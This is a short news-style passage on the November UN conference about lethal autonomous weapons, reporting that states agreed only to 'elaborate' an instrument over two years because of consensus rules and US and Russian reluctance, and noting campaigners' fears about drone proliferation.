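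The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries favoured a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States and Russia, which are developing such weapons, were reluctant to accept limits.

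The president expects it to become clear over the next two years which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones countries could regulate instead. Campaigners fear that the technology will spread before then. They say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the robot with the rifle, because its owner aims and fires the gun himself.
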